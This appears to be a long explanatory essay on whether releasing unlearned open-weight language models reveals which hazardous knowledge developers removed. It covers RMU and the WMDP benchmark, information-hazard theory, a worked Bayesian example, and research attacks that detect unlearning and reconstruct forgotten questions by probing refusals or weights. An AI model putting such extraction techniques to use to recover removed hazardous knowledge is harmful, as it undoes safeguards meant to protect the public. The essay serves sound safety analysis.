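# Whether releasing unlearned open-weight models advertises which knowledge developers consider hazardous

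## What an unlearned open-weight model is and what its release could reveal

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the program on a vast body of writing. Some of that writing could help a reader build a weapon or break into a computer network, so a developer may try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model before publishing it. The removal reflects a judgement about which knowledge is hazardous and which can stay, and an outsider who works out what is missing may learn something about that judgement. How much they can learn, and whether it would help anyone who wants to cause harm, are open questions.

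### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers of most such models publish the weights but withhold the training code and data, so the models are not open source in the usual sense. Outsiders therefore have to guess which documents a model was trained on.

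Nobody can recall the weights after publication. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it or post it elsewhere. Anything the weights reveal about what the developer removed therefore can't be withdrawn either. By contrast, a company that serves a model only through its own website can replace a version that reveals too much.

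Researchers call having a model's weights white-box access, and seeing only its answers black-box access. Open weights give everyone white-box access and let them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious users can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, including its training to refuse harmful requests. This gives developers a reason to try to remove the hazardous knowledge itself.

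### Removing knowledge from a model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) defines the goal using a set of examples, called the forget set. Under this definition, the changed model should no longer exhibit or retain what the examples demonstrate, and its performance on unrelated tasks should stay the same. Most methods also use a retain set, which contains ordinary material on which the developer wants no change. The base model is the version the developer starts from, which still has the knowledge.

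The forget set is finite, but the model should keep "everything else", as *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) puts it, and nobody can list that. So the developer never draws the boundary between the two exactly. A rephrased question may bring the knowledge back, or the damage may spread into neighbouring subjects. The experiments in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) suggest that existing methods tend either to leave knowledge that emphasis on a keyword can revive or to damage the model broadly.

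Much of the early work on unlearning was a response to privacy law. When a person demands the deletion of their records, a company could in principle train a new model from scratch without them. *Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses that retrained model as the standard, so a good method produces a model indistinguishable from it at a fraction of the cost. Leading language models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so their developers adjust the existing weights instead. Hazardous knowledge is also harder to remove than a customer record. It is spread across many documents, and Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it kept.

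In data filtering, the developer removes chosen documents before training, so the model never learns from them. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may lose useful abilities too. A filtered model raises the same worry as an unlearned one, since it also has a gap in its knowledge. But there may be no base model to compare it with, because the developer may never have trained a version that had the missing knowledge.

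In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model. They wanted a model that could still explain how to culture yeast but could no longer help with a dangerous pathogen. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%, its score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% after unlearning. On MMLU, a general exam across many academic subjects, its score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

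### What WMDP measures

The biosecurity questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after working out how an attacker might use a language model, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Researchers still treat WMDP as the specialised test for this kind of unlearning, as in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025).

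A public exam on weapon-making would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues asked about proxy knowledge, meaning related material they judged safe enough to use in research instead. Their questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. A low score suggests that a model lacks what an attacker would need, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

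To check whether the public questions work as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is one small model and a short list of questions, but the result suggests that unlearning proxy knowledge also removes related, more dangerous knowledge. A released model may therefore lack knowledge that its developer never listed publicly.

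### How RMU works

Those numbers come from a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text and leaves those for other text unchanged.

Li and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and pick one layer, fairly early in the series. They draw a random direction, fix it for the whole procedure and multiply it by a constant to get a target. Fine-tuning then minimises a sum of two penalties:

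total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the average squared distance between the model's activations on forget-set text and the random target. Minimizing it makes the activations large and meaningless, and later layers can make little use of them. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the model's activations on retain-set text and those of the frozen copy, so minimizing it preserves ordinary behaviour. The number α sets the balance between the two losses. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

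For biosecurity the forget set consisted of scientific papers that the question writers had drawn on, and for cybersecurity it consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. These are their results for three open-weight models, in percent correct before and after:

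| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The average MMLU score stayed steady, but scores fell sharply on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget sets. Scores on college biology and college computer science held up.

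It is less clear that RMU removes the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of the unlearned models did only slightly better than chance at picking the right answers, which is evidence of removal. But Li and colleagues concede that a method that edits three layers may obscure knowledge more than erase it, and Barez and colleagues cite later work that traces much of the effect to noise that the model injects when it processes hazardous text. If that is right, an unlearned model still contains something that responds to the hazardous subject, and anyone with the weights can look for it. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private, and say that unlearning on WMDP does not address people retraining an open model to restore what it lost.

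### What an outsider could learn

The signal is what an outsider learns from a release about which knowledge the developer considers hazardous. It can be coarse or fine, and a harmless case shows the range. Eldan and Russinovich, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, set out to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on text in which generic stand-ins replaced the names. Suppose someone published such a model without explanation. An outsider might establish any of the following:

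- that the developer removed something
- which broad domain it came from (fiction)
- which topic within the domain (the Harry Potter books)
- which item within the topic (a particular character or scene)

An unlearned model's release could reveal the domain, topic or item its developer considers hazardous. The domain might be biosecurity, the topic one line of research within it, and the item a single fact or technique. A developer might not mind outsiders learning the domain but mind very much if they learned the item. The topic and item are harder to identify when unlearning spills over into other knowledge, as RMU's did in virology, because the visible gap is then wider than the forget set.

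The signal can reach an outsider through three channels. One is the released model itself, including its behaviour and its weights. A model that handles most of biology well but does no better than guessing in one area is unusual, and the way it fails can be even more unusual. Li and colleagues attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with automatically generated prompts designed to force an answer. It still produced gibberish after 2,500 rounds, while the base model had answered within 50. A model that had never been trained on the subject would more likely produce a fluent wrong answer.

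Outsiders can also compare an unlearned model with its base model. Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B were all available for download before anyone unlearned anything from them, so each forms a version pair with its unlearned counterpart (two related models, one with the knowledge and one without). Leaving the base model's name off the release may not prevent this comparison. Bengio and colleagues describe research on inferring a model's heritage, meaning whether it is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another model (a distilled model is trained on another's outputs).

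Outsiders may also be able to learn what developers targeted from the papers, safety reports and benchmarks published with a model, without running any experiments. Li and colleagues explain in their paper which areas of biology and computer security they targeted and why, and they made the questions, code and unlearned models public.

### Two meanings of "Streisand effect"

People who suspect that removal draws attention often cite the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide information makes more people notice it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer, Kenneth Adelman, and a picture website for $50 million over an aerial photograph that showed her house in Malibu. The photograph was one of about 12,000 in a project documenting coastal erosion, and the lawsuit brought it far more attention. Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, coined the term in January 2005.

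In unlearning research, the phrase refers more narrowly to removal that makes the removed data easier to identify. This usage seems to go back to Golatkar, Achille and Soatto's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), a paper on image-recognition networks. The paper criticised an earlier proposal to judge forgetting by the change in a model's loss (its measured error on the data in question), because this could have the opposite of the intended effect and leave the sample "more noticeable".

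In one experiment by Golatkar and colleagues, a network had learned to recognise ten celebrities, and the task was to remove 100 photographs of one of them. A network retrained without those photographs got 15.3% of them wrong, since it could still recognise the person from the remaining pictures. A crude method that deleted the person from the list of possible answers got 100% wrong, which would not happen with a retrained network. Another method assigned random labels to the images it was meant to forget. The network's confidence on those images then clustered near the level expected from guessing, and Golatkar and colleagues concluded that such a model may reveal more about the images than the original did.

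By their own strict standard, removal succeeds when no test on the weights can distinguish the altered network from one trained without the data. They measure the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical, and prove that it is an upper bound on how much any such test can reveal about the removed data. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) likewise states that large differences from a retrained model can expose the forgotten samples through unusual behaviour.

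Meeting that standard would not remove the signal, however. When Golatkar and colleagues removed all the photographs of one person, the retrained network necessarily got 100% of them wrong too. The ceiling applies to what the weights add for someone who already knows what data remained, which an outsider examining a language model does not. A model that behaved exactly as if it had never seen a hazardous subject would still fail questions on it, and an outsider could notice. The everyday Streisand effect can also occur without the technical one, if a flawless removal is announced in a way that makes people curious.

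### The dispute

The worry is that a removal shows which directions well-informed people took seriously. This could help someone who wants to cause harm but knows little, and who faces many possible directions, most of them useless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for risks that come from drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even ones already known. Li and colleagues themselves held that a public benchmark could not list every area of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. On this view, the gaps in an unlearned open-weight model might permanently disclose what its developer took care not to write down.

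One reply is that little is left to disclose. Governments and AI companies openly name the dangerous domains, and Li and colleagues chose areas whose disclosure they thought unlikely to add significant risk, some of which a low-skilled person could learn about from routine online sources. If the base model is already public, an attacker can question it directly instead of studying the unlearned one. Anyone who can extract a fine-grained signal from a model's weights and recognise what it means probably knows the field well enough not to need it.

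## When pointing at a dangerous topic helps an adversary, in theory

A model that contains no dangerous facts can still help someone find them by showing where to look. Bostrom (2011) explained how this could happen in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it, and sorted these hazards partly by the kind of information spread.

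### Data, ideas and attention

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to copy it.

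An attention hazard can arise just from pointing to existing data or ideas. Bostrom counts it as a hazard because an adversary, meaning anyone who wants to cause serious harm, has countless ways to attempt it and must search for the ones most likely to work. Pointing out a few especially potent ones shortens the search. If a country's public debate is all about defending against viruses, for example, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons.

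If the removal worked, an unlearned model should carry little data hazard from the knowledge it has lost. It could carry an idea hazard if the gap revealed a possibility that an outsider had never considered. The main worry, though, is that the removal draws attention to a topic that is probably already in journals and textbooks among thousands of others.

Bostrom argues that the better defenders become at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. A developer who hires excellent experts to choose the forget set therefore gives an adversary better guidance than one who chooses it carelessly. Bostrom also warns that an adversary who discovers that someone tried to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it.

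Some people who work on biosecurity already act as if pointing at a dangerous topic can help an adversary. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) advises students that when a conversation drifts towards something dangerous, one option is to change the subject without giving the reason, because objecting might reveal to everyone present that the topic matters.

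None of this establishes how large the risk is. Bostrom catalogued ways information can do harm and explicitly set aside how common or serious each one is.

### Which adversaries a pointer would help

How much a pointer helps depends on who receives it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that defenders can share an easy finding widely if the likely adversaries are few and highly sophisticated, because those adversaries probably know it already or will rediscover it. They say that publicising even an easy finding can be risky if there are many unsophisticated adversaries, because a lot of them would never have found it alone. A state weapons programme with its own biologists would learn little from the gaps in a language model's knowledge, but an amateur might learn something.

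Amateurs most need a pointer to dangerous knowledge, but they also tend to be the least able to use it. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a terrorist does, because the terrorist may lack money, time, equipment or tacit knowledge (skill that people acquire through practice and seldom write down).

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, turn this into a general rule about publishing research. Publication does little for people who would have obtained the knowledge anyway or who can't apply it. Those who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The zone's range depends on the type of knowledge. Ready-made attack software extends it to people with almost no skill, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends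 it to very capable readers.

A pointer names a topic but gives no instructions, so anyone who follows it has to do everything else themselves. That suggests it would be most useful to fairly skilled people, perhaps those with real laboratory or programming skills who lack a specialist's sense of which topics are promising. It is hard to know how many such people want to cause mass harm. *Bioinfohazards*, an essay by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, suggests that biosecurity researchers are likely to think of dangerous possibilities that an attacker hasn't, because they are often better educated or more creative than the people they worry about and there are probably many more of them.

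Lewis and colleagues note that the people who produce hazardous information are often not the ones who misuse it. A well-meaning researcher could work out what a model is missing and post the answer online, where someone less skilled would read it. A fine-grained signal in a model's weights could therefore help an adversary even if anyone skilled enough to extract it has no need of it.

Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, describes how quickly concealment fails when attackers share what they learn. In his example, a pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but not their friends once they hear where it is. Concealment therefore works best against a first attack and worse against each later one. With open weights, people can run as many tests as they like on their own computers, and one person who succeeds can tell everyone else.

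### Secrecy that comes too late

Lewis and colleagues argue that both openness and secrecy can backfire. They mention historical episodes in which official concern about a class of weapon prompted others to pursue it, and they are especially wary of secrecy that begins late. When people argue in public about whether a finding should have been published, they draw attention to it and tell bad actors which approaches experts consider dangerous. They also give researchers who want notoriety a reason to produce similar findings.

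Unlearning is late in this sense if the base model is already public, because people can still download the knowledge the developer is trying to withdraw. But the harm that Lewis and colleagues describe comes from public controversy, which a quiet removal may not cause. Bostrom's version requires only that an adversary notice the concealment and draw the obvious conclusion.

Game theorists have studied a similar problem in physical security. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell 2007) models a defender who divides resources among several sites before an attacker chooses where to strike. Only the defender knows how vulnerable the sites are. Spending more on a weak site reduces the losses if it is attacked, but may also reveal the weakness and so make an attack more likely. Powell finds that secrecy generally matters more than matching spending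 to vulnerability, so the defender allocates resources in the same way however vulnerable the sites are, and the allocation reveals nothing about their vulnerability. The exception is when each extra unit of spending does more to protect the more vulnerable sites.

Removing only the most dangerous topic from a model may reveal as much to an adversary as putting extra guards on the weakest gate, while protecting less. An attacker who notices the guards still has to get past them, but someone who notices a gap in the model can look for the missing content in a library or another model.

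Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, assume the opposite in their model of governments and terrorists. They assume that spending on a site does not make terrorists more likely to know about it, because terrorists can't observe all such spending and may not know how to interpret what they do see. Open weights weaken the first reason, since anyone can inspect them, but an adversary might still not understand what they found.

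If concealment is so fragile, a developer might consider publishing the full list of removed topics. Computer security experts have long distrusted "security by obscurity", or protecting a system by hiding how it works. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) provides the first formal argument for their view. In its model, hackers choose which system to examine for flaws. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad hackers exploit them. Examining a closed system takes effort that examining an open one does not. Bad hackers usually gain more from a discovery, so they are more willing to make that effort. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers taking part, a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaws in a closed system than in an open one.

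By analogy, a developer who hides the list of removed topics leaves reconstructing it to the people with the strongest motive. But openness wins in this model of software security because well-meaning hackers get flaws repaired, and nobody can repair a published AI model once people have copied it. Bakerlee and Alexanian add that biological weaknesses are often vastly harder to fix than software ones. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn AI researchers not to assume that the lessons of software security apply to them. The case for openness is therefore much weaker for a list of hazardous topics than for a software bug.

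### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to illustrate how much a pointer could shorten a search. Suppose there are 64 topics, and exactly one of them would be useful to an adversary. The adversary tries them one at a time in random order, recognises the useful one on reaching it, and never tries the same topic twice. With n candidates, the useful topic is equally likely to be in any position from 1 to n, so

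average number of tries = (n + 1) / 2

For 64 topics this gives 32.5. Now suppose that public lists of hazards narrow the field to 8 topics, including the useful one. The average falls to 4.5. What a release adds depends on how it compares with those lists:

| What the adversary can see | Candidates left | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 32.5 |
| Public lists | 8 | 4.5 |
| Public lists and a release that removes the same 8 topics | 8 | 4.5 |
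| A release that singles out the useful topic | 1 | 1 |

The release adds nothing to what an adversary could already read if the developer removes exactly the topics on the public lists. If the developer removes only the useful topic, the release saves the adversary another 3.5 tries on average. The public lists account for 28 of the 31.5 tries that the adversary could save in this example.

Real developers make mistakes, and they remove some harmless topics too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a removal then reveals. Return to the 64 topics with no public lists, and suppose that the developer removes the useful topic with probability 0.9 and each of the other 63, independently, with probability 0.1. Before the release, any given topic has a probability of 1/64, or about 0.016, of being the useful one. After the adversary learns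 that the developer removed it, the probability is

(0.9 × 1/64) / (0.9 × 1/64 + 0.1 × 63/64) = 0.9 / 7.2 = 0.125

That is one chance in eight. The adversary also learns from the topics the developer left in place, each of which now has only about a 1 in 570 chance of being the useful one.

If the developer removes harmless topics half the time instead, the 0.1 in the formula becomes 0.5 and the result falls to 0.9 / 32.4, or about 0.028. The result depends on how much more often the developer removes a useful topic than a harmless one, a ratio of 9 to 1 in the careful case and 1.8 to 1 in the broad case. Accidental damage to neighbouring subjects, like RMU's in virology, has the same effect as deliberate broad removal if outsiders can't tell the two apart.

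Broad removal weakens the signal but doesn't eliminate it. An adversary who tries the removed topics first, and the rest only if those fail, needs 7.3 tries on average against the careful developer and 19.9 against the broad one. Even 19.9 is almost 40% fewer than a search with no information would need.

The same rule explains why copying a public list is harmless in this example. If the developer removes all 8 listed topics, it was no more likely to remove the useful topic than any of the other 7, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and each topic's probability of being the useful one stays at 1/8 (0.125). If the developer instead chose among the 8 at the careful rates (0.9 for the useful topic and 0.1 for each of the others), a removed topic's probability would rise to about 0.56. A release can therefore reveal more than a good public list already does.

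### When the signal could do real harm

The example takes a great deal for granted. It assumes that the adversary believes in the developer's expertise, that finding the right topic is the difficult part, and that a person who finds it can go on to use it. For a release to cause real harm by pointing, four conditions have to hold together:

- the signal is finer than public knowledge
- the adversary trusts the developer's judgement
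- choosing a topic is what holds the adversary back
- the adversary can get the content elsewhere

The usual reply to this worry is that the information is already public. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials and people in industry, and found the same disagreement. One state official described constant controversy between colleagues who feared that disclosure would "give terrorists ideas" and others who assumed that terrorists had probably had those ideas already. For an unlearned model, the reply can mean either that the dangerous content is public or that experts' judgment about which content is dangerous is public, and these have very different consequences.

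**Whether the signal is more specific than public knowledge.** The reply is strongest here, provided it refers to the experts' choice. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that revealing a vulnerability does less harm when terrorists probably know about it anyway. They suggest checking whether a casual observer could notice it or a directed internet search would find it. By that standard, a release that shows only that its developer worries about biological weapons reveals almost nothing.

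The reply is weaker when the information is more detailed. Bakerlee and Alexanian consider it generally safe to discuss official lists of dangerous organisms, and safe to mention that some companies fail to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but they would not name the companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews by a careers advice organisation, one expert similarly thinks that people must talk about biological threats but should avoid "very specific ideas". A public list may also be long and unranked, so if a developer removed knowledge of only three entries from a model, outsiders would learn which three it took most seriously.

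Bostrom thinks that repeating a public idea can create or worsen a hazard by making the idea more prominent. This is plausible for an obscure finding, but much less so for a domain that governments and newspapers discuss constantly, where one more mention can hardly change what an adversary notices.

How much an adversary learns from a removal depends on whether they trust the developer's judgement. A removal is informative only if the developer knows which topics are useful and acts on that knowledge, and an adversary may doubt both, whether or not the content is public. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developer has the expertise assumed in the example or removes each topic at random with probability 0.1. To them, the chance that the developer removed the useful topic is then 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the probability that a removed topic is the useful one falls from 0.125 to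 about 0.074.

The removal of a topic may be weak evidence that the topic is dangerous. A developer might remove it to avoid bad publicity or to satisfy its lawyers. It might also have taken its forget set from a public benchmark, in which case the removal reflects the judgement of the benchmark's makers, which anyone can read. Lewis and colleagues advise treating uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution. A developer who follows that advice will remove many topics that turn out to be harmless, so each removal is weaker evidence of danger. But an adversary could easily trust the choices of a developer known for employing leading specialists and removing very little.

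Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle. A piece of information is less hazardous when many other pieces are still missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous because supplying it makes the puzzle much easier. They add that this piece may be a practical skill rather than a fact. Pointing an adversary to a topic is therefore dangerous to the extent that knowing where to look is the hardest piece.

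It is doubtful that pointing at a dangerous topic helps an adversary build biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) draws on work by Sandberg and Nelson to describe the stages a typical attacker would go through. The attacker starts with an intention, develops it into a biological idea, and turns the idea into data such as a genome. They then have to turn the data into a living organism, culture and test it, and disperse it. Pointing at a topic helps only with the idea. Crawford and colleagues report that a lack of technical knowledge and precise implementation details has historically held back weapons programmes, particularly those of terrorists and poorly funded groups.

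The benefit of a pointer also depends on how long each topic takes to check. Suppose, again with invented figures, that checking a topic takes a day and carrying out the project takes two years. A perfect pointer then saves 31.5 days on average, about 4% of the total time. If checking a topic takes a month of laboratory work, the same pointer saves more than half of the total.

AI may be making pointers to dangerous topics more useful to adversaries. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, language models can write step-by-step biological protocols and solve specific problems for people who know what to ask for. If models make the later stages easier, knowing what to ask for becomes a larger share of the remaining difficulty. The quantity of public content doesn't support the reply here either, since an adversary with more material to search through has more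 use for a pointer.

**The adversary must be able to get the content elsewhere.** If the removed knowledge existed nowhere else, a pointer to it would lead nowhere and the removal would have worked. The pointer becomes usable because the content is in a library, another model or a public base model. The reply that the content is already public therefore supports the worry on this point, since public content meets the condition.

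An adversary who can question a public base model directly still has to decide what to ask about, so a pointer to the dangerous topic could help them. With only 64 topics, they could ask about all of them in an afternoon, and if they could recognise the useful one from the answers, the pointer would save them only that afternoon. It would save them much more time if the answers all sounded equally plausible and only an expert or an experiment could distinguish them.

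A developer may also reason that a topic will become prominent soon whatever they do. Bakerlee and Alexanian test this idea with a deliberately contrived calculation. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and will become widely known in 10 years if everyone stays silent. Making it widely known today would extend the period of exposure by half, from 20 years to 30. If risk grows in proportion to exposure, that adds 2.5% to the total risk.

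Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument from inevitability for a different reason. If every researcher assumes that someone else will publish, each can excuse publishing. They suggest asking instead what decision one would want the whole field to make. For unlearned models, this means considering many releases together. One developer's removals may be too noisy to reveal much, but if several developers with independent experts all removed the same obscure topic, an adversary who compared their models would have far better evidence than any single model provides.

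## What experiments on a single unlearned model reveal about its removed content

To compare several developers' removals, an adversary must first work out what each developer removed. Researchers have tested how well outsiders can do this, mostly out of concern for privacy. If a company deletes someone's records from a model at that person's request, the model shouldn't reveal whose records they were. In a typical experiment, researchers unlearn something from a model, then try to find what is missing without using the base model. An outsider with both models can do more. For example, *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) identifies concepts erased from image generators by comparing the weights before and after unlearning.

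The success rates in these experiments mean little without the chance level, since picking the right item from five is easier than picking it from thousands.

### Detecting that a developer removed something

At the most basic level, experiments can reveal that a model was unlearned. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) detected this with over 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing between "original" and "unlearned". They removed hazardous content, using WMDP for the forget set and the general exam MMLU for the material to keep. They unlearned with RMU and with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to treat its old answers as ones to avoid.

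Researchers put the same questions to the original and unlearned versions of a model and trained a small classifier to tell the two apart. One form of the classifier used only the text of the answers, and another used the activations just before the model chooses each token, which anyone with the weights can read. The two versions were easy to separate on WMDP questions. More surprisingly, the classifier also worked on questions unrelated to the removed content, where the answers shift only subtly. It worked especially well with the activations. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

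Chen and colleagues traced the effect to a consistent shift in the activations. In Yi-34B, the shift from RMU was visible at layer 13, though not always in the final layer. A classifier trained to detect RMU in one model also worked on others, so an outsider without the base model could train one on models they had unlearned themselves.

None of this identifies the removed subject. The classifier outputs only "original" or "unlearned", and because it works on unrelated questions, it must be detecting a side effect of the method. RMU might leave much the same trace after removing knowledge of poetry. Chen and colleagues used WMDP throughout, so their results can't show whether the trace varies with the subject.

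An adversary considering 64 possible topics can't rule out any of them just by knowing that the developer removed something. That knowledge does give the adversary a reason to examine this particular model, and Chen and colleagues warn that someone who knows a model has undergone unlearning may try to reverse-engineer what was removed. If the developer announces the unlearning, adversaries already know that something was removed.

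Chen and colleagues also used statistics of a model's output to judge whether a particular question belonged to the forget set. This signal is finer, but an outsider can use it only if they already have the right question.

### Identifying the category

The closest experiments on identifying a whole removed domain come from image recognition. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) inferred which category of picture a classifier had forgotten, using only the unlearned model. They tested five unlearning methods on standard datasets of handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects. Each dataset has ten categories, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

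Some of Zheng and colleagues' attacks need the weights and a small sample of the training data, while another needs only the probabilities that the model gives for each category. Several use the model to generate a typical picture of each category, then compare the model's confidence in these pictures, which shows a distinctive pattern for the forgotten category. They report high success rates.

These attacks rely on the image classifier's complete list of categories, so the outsider only has to determine which of ten labels was removed. Someone examining a language model would have no such list of subjects to check.

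Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker with sample pictures from every category could test the model on each and see where it fails. Broad exams allow the same approach with language models, since the unlearned Yi-34B did far worse on biosecurity than on general academic subjects. A low score alone might mean that the developer filtered the subject out of the training data or never had much data on it. But a low score combined with a test that detects unlearned models, like Chen and colleagues', would probably be enough to identify the removed domain.

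### Identifying the topic from answers alone

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested whether an outsider could identify removed content in finer detail using only the text of a model's answers. In each test, they chose a random entity, such as a fictional author, and made the model forget some facts about it while keeping others. The outsider had to name the entity and then reconstruct the questions that the model had learned not to answer.

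Au and colleagues used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B) and three unlearning methods: negative preference optimization (NPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and LUNAR. DPO trains the model to give a refusal instead of its old answer. LUNAR redirects the activations for forgotten questions towards those the model produces for questions it can't answer. Au and colleagues treat all three as methods that train a model to refuse, and their attack depends on those refusals. It combines names and question patterns into new questions, checks which ones the model refuses, and concentrates on the names that repeatedly produce refusals.

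The three datasets consist of invented material. TOFU contains facts about fictional authors, PISTOL contains relations between pairs of entities, and DUSK contains knowledge that overlaps between the forget set and the retained data. These are the averages over nine combinations of model and method:

| | DUSK | PISTOL | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 71 names | 552 ordered pairs | 223 names |
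| Entity identified by a single guess | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Entity identified by random questioning | 85% | 30% | 19% |
| Entity identified by the attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forgotten questions reconstructed | 86% | 95% | 87% |
| Reconstructed questions that were correct | 68% | 66% | 58% |

Random questioning used as many questions as the attack, so it is a more demanding comparison than a single guess. On DUSK, random questioning did nearly as well as the attack because 500 questions cover much of the small search space. On TOFU, the attack needed at most 5,000 of about 804,000 possible questions, and a version that stopped once its confidence was high enough needed about half as many.

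"Reconstructed" overstates what the attack did. A language model acting as judge counted a question as recovered if it was on the same topic as a forgotten one, even if the wording differed. Between a third and two-fifths of the attack's proposed questions were also false alarms. An outsider would therefore get a good list of what might have been removed, but some entries would be wrong.

The results show that a model can stop giving an answer and still reveal what the answer was about. In the PISTOL tests with NPO, the model's answers had no words in common with the correct ones, which the usual measure counts as perfect forgetting, but the attack still reconstructed 96% of the forgotten questions. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers other questions about the patient normally but refuses that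 one, the refusal reveals the link.

The outsider starts the attack with considerable help, a set of retained questions (known to be outside the forget set) that includes the forgotten entity's name. Au and colleagues acknowledge that building a list of candidates becomes substantially harder if the target never appears in the retained material. Someone examining a released model would have to write that list themselves.

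Nearly all the tests also involved a single forgotten entity. When Au and colleagues removed two, the attack always ranked both above every other candidate, but it did not always return the right number of removed entities. For one pair of TOFU authors, it did so in only four of nine runs. A forget set for hazardous knowledge could contain hundreds of topics, far more than they tested.

Other work suggests that the traces in a model's answers depend heavily on the unlearning method. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven methods on TOFU's fictional authors to find out whether an attacker who sees only the model's responses could tell forgotten questions from others. Four methods (including DPO and RMU) failed, three were borderline, and four (including NPO) passed.

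NPO's success is hard to reconcile with Au and colleagues' reconstruction of 94% of the questions that models had forgotten through NPO. The two attacks' different aims may explain some of the discrepancy. Au and colleagues gathered evidence about one entity over hundreds or thousands of questions, so even a faint tendency to refuse could add up to a detectable pattern. Tiwary and colleagues also found that NPO did poorly at preserving the knowledge it was supposed to keep. None of the eleven methods combined effective forgetting with preserving other knowledge and hiding what had been forgotten.

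### Identifying a single question from the weights

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, made 258 unlearned models and found that an outsider with the weights could identify individual forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy.

In the main test, Deepak and colleagues removed one question and its answer from Llama-2 7B, then gave the outsider five questions, including the removed one. They ran this test on 101 models. The removed question was about one of TOFU's fictional authors in 71 of them, and about a real public figure from the RWKU dataset in the other 30. In the easy version the five questions came from the whole dataset, and in the hard version they were all about the same person.

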